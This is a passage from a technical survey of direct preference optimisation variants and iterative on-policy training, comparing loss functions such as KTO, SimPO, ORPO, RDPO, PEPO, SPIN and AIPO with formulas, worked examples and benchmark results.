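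KTO gives little weight to an answer that is far on the wrong side of the baseline. It weights each answer's gradient in proportion to $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$, where $u = \beta\rho - z$. This factor is largest, at 0.25, when $u = 0$, and falls to 0.045 when $u$ is 3 or −3, whereas DPO's weight is close to its maximum at a margin of −3. KTO's low weight helps if the label is a mistake but hurts if the example is simply difficult.

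KTO's baseline depends on the policy, but training treats it as a constant when computing gradients. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) criticises KTO for this kind of shortcut because the updates don't exactly minimise the stated loss and could in principle fail to converge.

### Dropping the reference model

SimPO, or simple preference optimisation, removes the reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens. Let $a_w$ and $a_l$ be the average log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected answers, so that $a_w = \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)/|y_w|$. Meng, Xia and Chen introduced the loss in 2024:

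$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta a_w - \beta a_l - \gamma\big).$$

The target margin $\gamma$ keeps a pair's weight above one half until $\beta(a_w - a_l)$ exceeds $\gamma$.

DPO adds up log ratios over the whole answer, so the same small change per token counts ten times as much in a 500-token answer as in a 50-token one. Averaging over tokens makes it count equally in both. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier loss, RRHF, that divided log-probabilities by length when training on ranked lists of answers.

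*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) points out that SimPO behaves like a loss whose reference model is uniform. Such a model gives every token the same log-probability, so its contributions to the average log-probabilities of the two responses cancel. SimPO avoids running a reference model, but its loss has no term that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

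ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimisation, also has no reference model, and it combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced it in 2024. With $P = e^{a}$ for the length-normalised probability of an answer, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log P_w - \lambda\log\sigma(o_w - o_l), \qquad o = \log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

If the chosen answer has an average log-probability of −0.5 per token and the rejected one −0.7, then $P$ is 0.61 for the chosen answer and 0.50 for the rejected one. The two answers differ by 0.45 in log odds, compared with 0.2 in average log-probability.

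ORPO's single training stage is a weakness. Gorbatovski and colleagues show that the preference term already contains $-\log P_w$, so the separate imitation term may be redundant. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. One-stage ORPO reached 14.8%, while supervised fine-tuning followed by the preference term alone reached 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. When they kept the imitation term in the second stage, the win rate was 13.4%. In a similar set-up, multiplying the log odds by a tuned $\beta$ added another 3.5 percentage points.

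### Using the strength of a preference

A chosen–rejected label doesn't record whether the labeller was nearly certain or almost indifferent. If a judge gives a probability $q$ that the first answer is better, the DPO loss can use it directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{soft}} = -q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m).$$

The best margin is $\log(q/(1-q))$, which is finite unless the judge is completely certain. This avoids the problem with unanimous labels even if each pair has only one judgement.

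Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used soft labels to train Llama 3 8B to debate. Their judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, assigned a confidence to each side, and the researchers converted differences in confidence into values of $q$. Two versions of the method beat a model trained with ordinary DPO in 71% and 67% of debates, and a third version narrowly beat both. The loss also included a small supervised term, so soft labels may not explain the whole improvement.

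Ties need a different model of choice, because Bradley–Terry gives them no probability. Chen and colleagues adapted two older extensions from statistics. In the one by Rao and Kupper, a labeller declares a tie when the difference falls below a threshold $\alpha$:

$$p(\text{win}) = \sigma(m - \alpha), \qquad p(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha} - 1)\,\sigma(m-\alpha)\,\sigma(-m-\alpha).$$

The researchers set $e^\alpha = 3$, so that equally good answers tie half the time. At a margin of 1, the chosen answer wins with probability 0.48, loses with probability 0.11 and ties otherwise. The loss is the negative log-probability of the observed outcome, so training on tied pairs moves the margin towards zero. Davidson's model works similarly but gives ties a probability proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities.

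To test this on translation, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They paired the best with the worst as a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. Training with ordinary DPO on the tied pairs, as if each had a real winner, made the translations worse. The tie-aware losses could use the same pairs without this harm. Ties also kept policies closer to the reference model, even under ordinary DPO, because when $p = 0.5$ the optimal policy has the same ratio between the two responses' probabilities as the reference model.

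Ratings carry more information than either. In February 2026, Viano, Zhou and colleagues, in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, proposed losses that combine a label with the gap $G$ between the two answers' ratings. Their RDPO adds the rating, multiplied by a constant $c$, to the reward in the RLHF objective. The usual derivation then gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RDPO}} = -\log\sigma(m - cG).$$

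The best margin is $cG$ higher than DPO's, so pairs with a large rating gap end up further apart. Another loss, ML-RDPO, treats the rating gap as a noisy measurement of the reward gap, with variance $V$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ML\text{-}RDPO}} = -\log\sigma(m) + \frac{(G - m)^2}{2V}.$$

This is DPO plus the squared loss from the previous subsections.

The theoretical gain is largest when rewards vary widely. If one answer's reward is 5 higher than the other's, labellers pick the worse answer only about once in 150 comparisons, so it takes hundreds of labels to distinguish a difference of 5 from one of 6. The known guarantees for learning from labels alone therefore require data that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Viano and colleagues prove that the data ML-RDPO needs grows only polynomially if the ratings are unbiased and have Gaussian noise. For RDPO, they prove an error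 bound that depends on the smaller of DPO's error and the error in the ratings. The bound requires the right value of $c$, which depends on a rating error that developers don't know.

The experiments compared the losses on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six model-benchmark combinations and came second or third in the others. Swapping the two ratings in up to 30% of pairs barely affected RDPO at a moderate $c$ but quickly harmed it when $c$ was four times as large. ML-RDPO still beat DPO when half the pairs had no rating.

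The ML-RDPO result is weaker evidence about combining labels with ratings than it appears. Setting the derivative of its loss to zero gives the best margin, $m = G + V\sigma(-m)$. The researchers tuned $V$ to 0.01, so the label can shift this margin by at most 0.01. At that setting, ML-RDPO is almost the same as Distilled DPO, which did worse in the comparison but used a different learning rate.

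The losses differ as follows. The last column gives the best margin when a single label, or any number of identical ones, favours the chosen answer:

| Loss | Formula | Training example | Reference model? | Best margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(m)$ | Pair | Yes | Infinite |
| Hinge | $\max(0, 1-m)$ | Pair | Yes | 1 or more |
| IPO | $(m-\tfrac12)^2/\beta^2$ | Pair | Yes | 0.5 |
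| REBEL | $(m-G)^2$ | Pair with reward gap | Previous policy | $G$ |
| KTO | $\lambda[1-\sigma(\pm(\beta\rho-z))]$ | Good or bad answer | Yes | No finite target |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta a_w-\beta a_l-\gamma)$ | Pair | No | No finite target |
| ORPO | $-\log P_w-\lambda\log\sigma(o_w-o_l)$ | Pair | No | No finite target |
| Soft labels | $-q\log\sigma(m)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$ | Pair with probability | Yes | $\log(q/(1-q))$ |
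| Rao–Kupper, for a win | $-\log\sigma(m-\alpha)$ | Pair or tie | Yes | Infinite |
| RDPO | $-\log\sigma(m-cG)$ | Pair with rating gap | Yes | Infinite |
| ML-RDPO | $-\log\sigma(m)+(G-m)^2/2V$ | Pair, ideally with rating gap | Yes | Between $G$ and $G+V$, if rated |

### Over-optimisation on fixed data

A finite target doesn't solve the more general problem that a model can get worse as it continues training on fixed preference data. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained three models with DPO for several epochs and measured each checkpoint's win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2. The win rate rose at first and then fell sharply. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss didn't select the best checkpoint, so that loss is an unreliable guide even within a single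 run.

The KL penalty in RLHF averages over the policy's own answers, whereas every loss of the form $f(\beta\Delta)$ covers only the pairs in the data. For small margins,

$$f(m) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,m + \tfrac12 f''(0)\,m^2.$$

The second term rewards a larger margin and the third penalises its square, but only on training pairs, so a policy can move probability to answers outside the data without changing either term. Rare answers inside the data are also a risk, because DPO sets no finite target for the margin of a poor answer that appears once and wins because of a noisy label.

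Theorists describe the risk with a concentrability coefficient, which measures how well the data cover a policy. For one prompt it is

$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution of answers in the dataset. Suppose that three answers make up 60%, 39% and 1% of the data. A policy that always gives the first has a coefficient of 1.7, and one that always gives the third has a coefficient of 100. Guarantees for DPO depend on the largest coefficient of any policy, because the method might wrongly settle on the third answer. A method that avoids over-optimisation should depend only on the coefficient of the good policy it is competing with.

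Earlier methods, including $\chi^2$PO, which adds a stronger penalty than KL, and DPO with a supervised term, rate answers pessimistically when there is little data on them. But their guarantees assume that the data came from the reference model or another known policy. UltraFeedback's answers come from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outside developers can't obtain.

Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, uses disagreement between models instead. It splits the data into $L$ parts and trains a separate small adapter on each with a slightly more cautious version of DPO. To answer a prompt, it takes the lowest probability that any of the models gives to each answer, after adjusting for the different zero points of their implicit rewards. Ignoring that adjustment, three models might give:

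| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Two of the models rank A first, but the third gives it very little probability, so PEPO mostly answers B. It can do this without listing every answer. It samples an answer from one model and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any of the models gives that answer, divided by the probability the sampled model gives it. Here it would accept half the samples, and it would need more attempts if the models disagreed more.

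With probability at least $1-\delta$, PEPO's shortfall in the RLHF objective against any comparison policy $\pi^*$ is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)\, e^{R}\, |\mathcal{X}|\, |\mathcal{A}|^2 \log(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

ignoring some smaller factors. $R$ is the largest possible reward, $N$ the number of pairs, $|\mathcal{X}|$ the number of prompts and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of possible answers. The coefficient is that of $\pi^*$ alone, averaged over prompts, and the method doesn't need to know $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$.

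The proof covers only the tabular setting, in which the model learns each answer's probability separately. For a language model with about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token answers, the bound is uninformative. The theorem would also require more than 7,000 models in the ensemble, but the experiments used two or three.

In experiments, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off instead of falling. At the best epoch for each method, PEPO beat the starting Llama 8B model in 76.1% of comparisons, against 70.7% for $\chi^2$PO and 69.7% for DPO with a supervised term. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. These tests used a faster approximation that combines the models token by token. Because PEPO produces a group of models instead of a single new set of weights, Barla and colleagues recommend it only as the last step of training.

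### How much the choice of loss matters

Lambert writes that the choice among these algorithms matters far less than the initial model and the data. Tang and colleagues' experiments support the claim that the choice of loss matters little, because the losses they tested reached similar trade-offs between quality and drift once they had tuned $\beta$ for each. The best values of $\beta$ differed greatly.

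Two later comparisons covered more losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues put every loss through the same two-stage procedure and tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, used default settings and trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The first two columns below are win rates from Gorbatovski and colleagues, and the last two are accuracies from Li, all in per cent:

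| Training | Summaries, Llama 3B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | GSM8K, Qwen 1.5B | GSM8K, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 35.6 | 2.6 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 91.2 | 19.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 19.1 | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 21.5 | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 20.9 | – | – |
| KTO | – | – | 51.2 | 80.2 |

After tuning, the four pairwise losses are nearly indistinguishable on summaries, and their uncertainty ranges of about two points overlap on Arena-Hard. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that all four beat the four pointwise losses they tested, which push each answer up or down separately and scored only 13.5% to 17.3% on Arena-Hard. If the eight losses were split into two groups of four at random, this result would occur once in 70 times. The same happened with Mistral 7B, but results for the 3B model were mixed.

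They suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity on raising or lowering the scores of all answers to a prompt together, which doesn't improve the ranking. KTO also treats answers separately, but this comparison didn't include it.

Li found that none of 19 alternatives significantly outperformed DPO on the 1.5B model, using five runs of each and correcting for the number of tests. Li concludes that changing the loss is worth about one percentage point, but the test is too weak to support that figure, since even ORPO's average, 4.1 points above DPO's, wasn't significantly different. For 12 of the loss functions, a fault in how the software ordered the data also made all five runs end with identical training losses, so those runs weren't independent.

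SimPO was the only loss that differed significantly from DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse. At Li's settings, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, a pair's weight falls to one half only when the average log-probability per token is 5 higher for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. The chosen answer's tokens would then typically be about 150 times as likely as the rejected answer's. This is hardly realistic, so the weight stays almost constant throughout training. This may have contributed to SimPO's poor result, but it can't be the whole explanation, because SimPO ranked first on the 7B model with the same settings.

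That reversal at 7B is mostly due to formatting, because Li's main score counts only answers in the expected format. Under a looser rule for extracting the answer, SimPO's accuracy falls to about 80.9% and supervised fine-tuning's rises to about 80.3%. The choice of method hardly mattered on other tests. On MATH, a harder set of problems, five methods applied to the 1.5B model scored within 0.54 points of one another.

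The starting model affects accuracy more than the choice of preference loss does. After DPO, the 0.5B model scored 34% on GSM8K and the 7B model scored 84%, but they had scored 20% and 76% before this training, so the gap was already there. The choice of loss still matters, since accuracy differed between losses by up to 13.6 points at 1.5B and 5.6 points at 7B.

Neither comparison tested the claim about preference data, since each changed the loss but kept the pairs fixed. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of data in the supervised stage and found that, with every loss, 5% to 10% of the roughly 208,000 conversations was enough to reach at least 95% of the final score. Beyond that, more data of the same kind added little.

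Other evidence on preference pairs is scattered. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, selecting a small share of the pairs helped more than changing the loss, and Chen and colleagues improved DPO's summaries by removing near-ties. By contrast, AuxDPO's large gain over DPO came from changing the loss alone, though only its developers have reported it. Developers also disagree about what makes a good pair. Lambert reports that the Tülu 3 team wanted some answers to come from the model being trained, whereas the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 teams took chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. Those two teams reasoned that the difference in quality between the answers matters more than which models wrote them.

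## Fresh answers and repeated rounds

The DPO loss is computed only on the answers in its training pairs, even when the model itself generated them. As the model changes during training, it starts to produce answers unlike those in the old pairs, and the loss can't correct them. Many developers therefore sample new answers from the updated model, label them and train again.

### How rounds improve coverage

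The concentrability coefficient in the last section measures coverage, or how well the data represent a policy's answers, one answer at a time. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, measure it through features, so that similar answers can stand in for one another. Each answer has a feature vector $\phi(x,y)$, and the policy has the form

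$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\theta^\top \phi(x,y)}.$$

Let $V(\pi)$ be the covariance matrix of the features when $\pi$ answers a prompt, averaged over prompts. The coverage of the target policy $\pi^*$ by a sampling policy $\pi$ is

$$C(\pi \to \pi^*) = \min\big\{\, C : V(\pi^*) \preceq C\, V(\pi) \,\big\}.$$

The condition $\preceq$ means that in every direction of feature space, the target's answers have at most $C$ times the variance of the sampled answers, and a low $C$ is good.

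Suppose the only feature is whether an answer includes a worked example. The target policy includes one in 50% of its answers and the current policy in 1%. The variances are 0.25 and about 0.01, so the coverage is about 25. Two answers from the current policy differ on this feature in only 2% of pairs, and the other 98% carry no information about it. If one round of training raises the rate to 10%, the coverage improves to 2.8 and 18% of the next pairs differ on the feature.

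Kim and colleagues prove that plain on-policy DPO benefits from this process without any special exploration. They assume that:

- labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with a fixed reward;
- the target has the form above, with parameters at most a distance $R$ from the starting policy's;
- the target's answers vary in every feature direction;
- coverage worsens with distance from the target in a fairly regular way.

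Each round samples a new batch from the latest policy and finds the exact minimum of the DPO loss, always with the original reference model. If the batch is large enough, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size.

Let $C$ now be the worst coverage by any policy within $R$ of the target. To bring the parameter error down to $\varepsilon$ when rewards are bounded, the two approaches need roughly

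$$n_{\text{fixed}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

comparisons, ignoring constants, dimension and some logarithms. The first expression is a worst-case lower bound for any method that samples only from the starting policy. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the figures are 100,000 and about 4,000.

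On-policy sampling still needs a first batch of at least order $C$, because rare answers have to turn up before anyone can compare them. The theorem's constants are also large, so with $\beta R = 1$ it requires batches more than 2,800 times $C$, even before accounting for the number of features. The theorem explains why rounds help, but developers can't use it to choose a batch size.

Kim and colleagues' summarisation experiment isolates the effect of fresh answers well by comparing five rounds of DPO, each with new answers, with five passes over the first round's pairs. The fresh rounds brought large gains, while quality declined after the first pass over the fixed pairs. With Llama 3 8B Instruct on general chat, three fresh rounds reached a length-adjusted win rate of 45.4% on AlpacaEval 2, against 41.3% for three passes over fixed data. However, the fixed data did better by more than a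 point on two of six other benchmarks.

### The iterative procedure

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, gave the name "Iterative DPO" to their version of this procedure. A typical implementation looks like this:

```
policy = fine_tuned_model

for each round:
    reference = policy        # or keep the original model
    pairs = []
    for each prompt x:
        answers = sample(policy, x, N)
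        scores  = outside_signal(x, answers)
        if scores are not all equal:
            pairs.add(x, best(answers), worst(answers))
    policy = train_DPO(policy, reference, pairs)
```

The outside signal can be a reward model, a person or an answer key. Self-rewarding training replaces it with the model's own judgements. In online DPO, a round can be as short as a single batch, which keeps the pairs close to the current policy. Later updates in a longer round use answers from a slightly outdated policy.

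### Resetting the reference model

The choice of reference model changes what the rounds are aiming for. If the original model remains the reference, every exact round has the same solution, and new data only improve the estimate of it. If each round uses the previous policy as its reference, as in REBEL, the changes accumulate. With a fixed reward, the exact solutions are

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{T-1}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \;\propto\; \cdots \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{T r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

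The last expression is also the solution of a single round with coefficient $\beta/T$. For the three-answer example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and $\beta = 1$, this gives:

| Rounds | A | B | C | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1.29 |

The second round's divergence is only 0.18, because it measures the distance from the first round's policy. The objective doesn't penalise the total divergence, so with enough rounds the policy always answers C, however large $\beta$ is.

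A developer who trusts the reward may want this, since it raises the expected reward just as a lower $\beta$ would. Kim and colleagues regard it as a flaw because the policy moves past the intended solution. They recommend either keeping the original reference model or correcting the reward before each round:

$$\hat r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - c \log\frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

With $c = \beta$, an exact round gives the same policy as one that uses the original reference model. With a smaller positive $c$, the policy approaches $\pi_0\, e^{r/c}$ over repeated rounds, so $c$ replaces $\beta$ as the KL coefficient.

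In their experiments, REBEL peaked at 43.8% on AlpacaEval 2 in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, while the corrected version was still improving in the fifth round, at 44.1%. This is weak evidence for the explanation. The REBEL runs raised $\beta$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$ over the first three rounds. If each round were solved exactly, the values of $1/\beta$ would add up, and the first round would account for about 99% of the total tilt. Exact compounding therefore can't explain a decline after round three.

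The $\beta/T$ formula also holds only if the labels have Bradley–Terry noise or the loss fits reward gaps directly, as REBEL's does. Many pipelines instead always label the highest-scoring answer "chosen". DPO then has no finite optimum even in the first round, and how far the model drifts depends on how long training runs.

### Labels from a reward model

Xu and colleagues applied their procedure to DPO and to a loss of their own, Pairwise Cringe. This loss raises the log-probability of the chosen answer. For each token of the rejected answer, it also samples an alternative from the model's five most likely other tokens and pushes the rejected token's score below the alternative's. DPO has no such control over which tokens gain when a rejected one loses. With $M = \log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi(y_l \mid x)$, the loss is

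$$\mathcal{L} = \sigma\left(\frac{b - M}{\tau}\right)\left[-\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \alpha \sum_t \log\frac{e^{s_t^*}}{e^{s_t^*} + e^{s_t}}\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the score of the rejected token at position $t$ and $s_t^*$ that of the alternative. The factor in front reduces the loss once the chosen answer is sufficiently more likely than the rejected one, with $b$ and $\tau$ setting where and how sharply. The loss has no reference model.

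The full recipe, Pairwise Cringe Optimization, began with a Llama 7B model and 10,000 human-labelled pairs. After training on these, the model wrote four answers to each of 20,000 new prompts. A reward model scored the answers, and the best and worst for each prompt formed a pair. The researchers then trained the fine-tuned starting model again on the old and new pairs together, rather than continuing from the first round's weights.

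On AlpacaFarm, where an LLM judge compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the second round raised DPO's win rate from 50.2% to 53.6% and Pairwise Cringe's from 52.0% to 54.7%. PPO reached 48.5%. Some of the second-round gain may come from the additional prompts, since the first round had only half as many.

### Existing answers as the chosen side

In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) needed no preference labels. Their method, SPIN, takes the chosen answer from a supervised fine-tuning dataset and the rejected answer from the current model. Each round applies the DPO loss with the previous policy as the reference. The dataset limits how much the model can improve. Once the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's, the chosen and rejected answers look alike and training stops making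 progress.

If $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the dataset's distribution, an exact round gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a single round reproduces the dataset's distribution. In general, each round multiplies the error in the log odds between two answers by $1 - 1/\beta$. With $\beta = 5$, the error shrinks by a fifth. With $\beta = 0.1$, it becomes nine times as large and changes sign, so exact rounds would overshoot the target by more each time. Exact rounds converge only if $\beta$ exceeds 0.5.

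Chen and colleagues nevertheless trained SPIN with $\beta = 0.1$ for the first three rounds, and the model improved in each, presumably because training at low learning rates stayed far from the exact solution. They raised $\beta$ to 5 for the fourth round, when the model was close to convergence.

The experiment started with a version of Mistral 7B already trained on UltraChat200k, which generated an answer to each of 50,000 prompts from that dataset. Over four rounds, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2. One more epoch of supervised training on the same dataset instead lowered the score to 57.2, while ordinary DPO on about 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4 reached 61.3. Extra epochs in the first round didn't raise the score as much as a second round did, though this comparison slightly favours the second round because it added 50,000 new pairs to the previous 50,000.

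Chen and colleagues describe the method as using human-annotated data, but UltraChat's dialogues came from OpenAI's models. The experiment shows that a weaker model can learn more from a stronger model's answers than it would by imitation alone, but it doesn't test whether the same is true of human answers.

### Checking the final answer

An answer key can supply the labels for mathematics problems. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K problem from Llama 2 70B Chat. They paired solutions that reached the correct number with solutions that didn't, up to ten pairs per problem, without checking the reasoning steps. Each round started from the previous round's policy and also used it as the reference model. The training loss was the DPO loss plus the usual supervised term for the chosen answer, averaged over its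 tokens.

With a weight of 1 on the supervised term and $\beta = 0.1$, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1% in the first round. DPO without the supervised term reached only 61.8% on the same pairs, and the chosen solutions became less likely during training. On MATH, DPO without the term scored 12.4%, no better than the 12.5% before training.

The supervised term doesn't always help. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) found that adding it to iterative training lowered the performance of models that solve problems over several turns. The paper attributes this to the term narrowing the model's distribution, which would give the model less varied answers to learn from in later rounds.

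Pang and colleagues also tested whether the rounds themselves mattered. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, but a second round with fresh solutions reached 78.0%. Here are the scores by round for the methods so far:

| Method and test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | 32.0 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – |
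| Iterative DPO, AlpacaFarm | 36.7 | 50.2 | 53.6 | – | – |
| SPIN, six-benchmark average | 58.1 | 60.8 | 62.1 | 63.0 | 63.2 |
| Iterative reasoning, GSM8K | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| Iterative reasoning, science questions | 77.8 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 | – |
| Iterative reasoning, MATH | 12.5 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 20.8 | – |

The gains shrink in every row. On the reasoning tasks, this is partly because each round reuses the same prompts and the model makes fewer mistakes on them. On the science questions, the number of usable pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because the model answered many questions correctly every time. Pang and colleagues sampled at a higher temperature in later rounds to produce more wrong answers.

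### Why answers grow longer

Repeated rounds can amplify reward models' bias towards long answers. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, found that spreading the same number of pairs over more rounds improved benchmark scores but made answers much longer. They suspect that the DPO loss contributes, because two answers from the same model are hard to tell apart. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, chosen and rejected answers averaged 0.86 when the model wrote both and 0.64 in UltraFeedback, whose answers come from many models.

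Their loss, AIPO, changes the margin a pair has to reach. Let $s_{\mathrm{ref}} = \log\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big)$, which is positive if the reference model already favours the chosen answer. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AIPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(m - \alpha\beta s_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) - \frac{\lambda}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

The change gives more weight to pairs that the reference model and the reward model rank the same way, and less to the rest. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a pair with $s_{\mathrm{ref}} = 10$ starts with a weight of 0.62 and a pair with $s_{\mathrm{ref}} = -10$ with 0.38, whereas DPO starts both at 0.5. Because long answers usually have lower log-probabilities, the change also tends to give more weight to pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter.

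It reduces the variety of answers. Without the supervised term, and with Bradley–Terry labels, the exact solution is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1+\alpha}\, e^{r/\beta}$, so the probabilities of two equally good answers move further apart unless they start equal. If they start at 0.6 and 0.4 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the more likely answer rises to 0.65 after one round and 0.96 after five, provided that each round resets the reference model.

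On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-adjusted win rate of 46.2% with AIPO. With SPPO, another iterative method, it reached 38.8% using the same prompt source and reward model. AIPO's answers were slightly shorter than SPPO's on Llama but longer on Mistral 7B. On Arena-Hard, the two methods scored about the same with Llama (33.8% and 34.0%), even though Shen and colleagues had picked AIPO's best round by its score on that benchmark.

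### The cost of fresh pairs

Every round must generate and score new answers before training can begin. SPIN took 1.45 hours on eight GPUs to generate 50,000 answers and 4.3 to 8.6 hours to train. Generation takes far longer in methods that sample dozens of answers per prompt.

Training on selected pairs can reduce the compute needed for training. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, used only 25% of the pairs from each online round and reached a length-adjusted win rate of 55.0% on AlpacaEval 2. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, point out that this approach generates answers to all the prompts and then discards most of those answers. Their system, DOTA, chooses promising prompts first and generates answers only for those.

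DOTA scores a pair by the size of the gradient it would produce. Computing this exactly requires both the policy and the reference model. Zhang and colleagues argue that the two models stay so close in online training that the reference model hardly matters, so they estimate the score from the policy's log-likelihood ratio alone, a measure they call preference perplexity. On three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, DOTA cut total computation to about a third without lowering performance across 13 tasks.

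Matching the full dataset shows that a subset is enough, but a random subset might do just as well. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random choice with a different selection method, which picks the prompts with the most uncertain answers and then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. With the same number of labels, this method had no consistent advantage over random choice, and each cycle took about 20 times as long, though it did prevent some runs of Gemma 2B from collapsing. The study covered only one selection method and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so its results don't rule out a benefit from DOTA.

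Oh and colleagues also found that fresh answers don't protect a model from a poor reward signal. When they used a small, weak reward model to label the answers, the trained model's win rates according to that reward model often exceeded 90%, but its accuracy on general benchmarks could fall by more than 10 percentage points.

### Fresh pairs or large differences in quality

The Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 teams paired answers from a strong model with answers from a weak one. This approach rests on the delta learning hypothesis, which researchers proposed in 2025. It holds that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than which model wrote the answers. If this is right, developers could avoid repeated sampling. Such pairs also don't need a judge, because the stronger model's answer is labelled as the preferred one.

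Shen and colleagues have some evidence for the opposing view. They ranked two sets of answers to UltraFeedback prompts with the same reward model and trained Mistral 7B on each. Training on the model's own answers gave a length-adjusted win rate of 23.7%, against 20.8% for answers from other models. The answers within the self-written pairs were more alike, so they probably also differed less in quality. But the researchers didn't hold the difference in quality constant between the two sets, and the model trained on its own answers wrote about 35% more text.

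Kim and colleagues' definition of coverage suggests how both views could be partly right. Under this definition, coverage depends on whether the answers vary in the features that distinguish the target policy, regardless of who wrote them. A strong–weak pair may differ in accuracy or clarity in ways that the trained model's own answers rarely do, but it may also differ in style or vocabulary in ways that don't help. Fresh answers are more likely to contain the model's current mistakes, but if the model makes the same mistake every time, its answers can't form a pair that corrects it.

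Mixing data from two sources can avoid some of these problems. Kim and colleagues analyse a mixture that takes half its data from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, designed in advance to vary the features as informatively as possible. In theory, this mixture reaches the target accuracy in two rounds, and the amount of data needed no longer depends on how well the starting policy covers the target. But designing the fixed distribution requires a separate optimisation for every prompt, which would be difficult with a real language model.

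## How DPO compares with reinforcement learning, and where it is used

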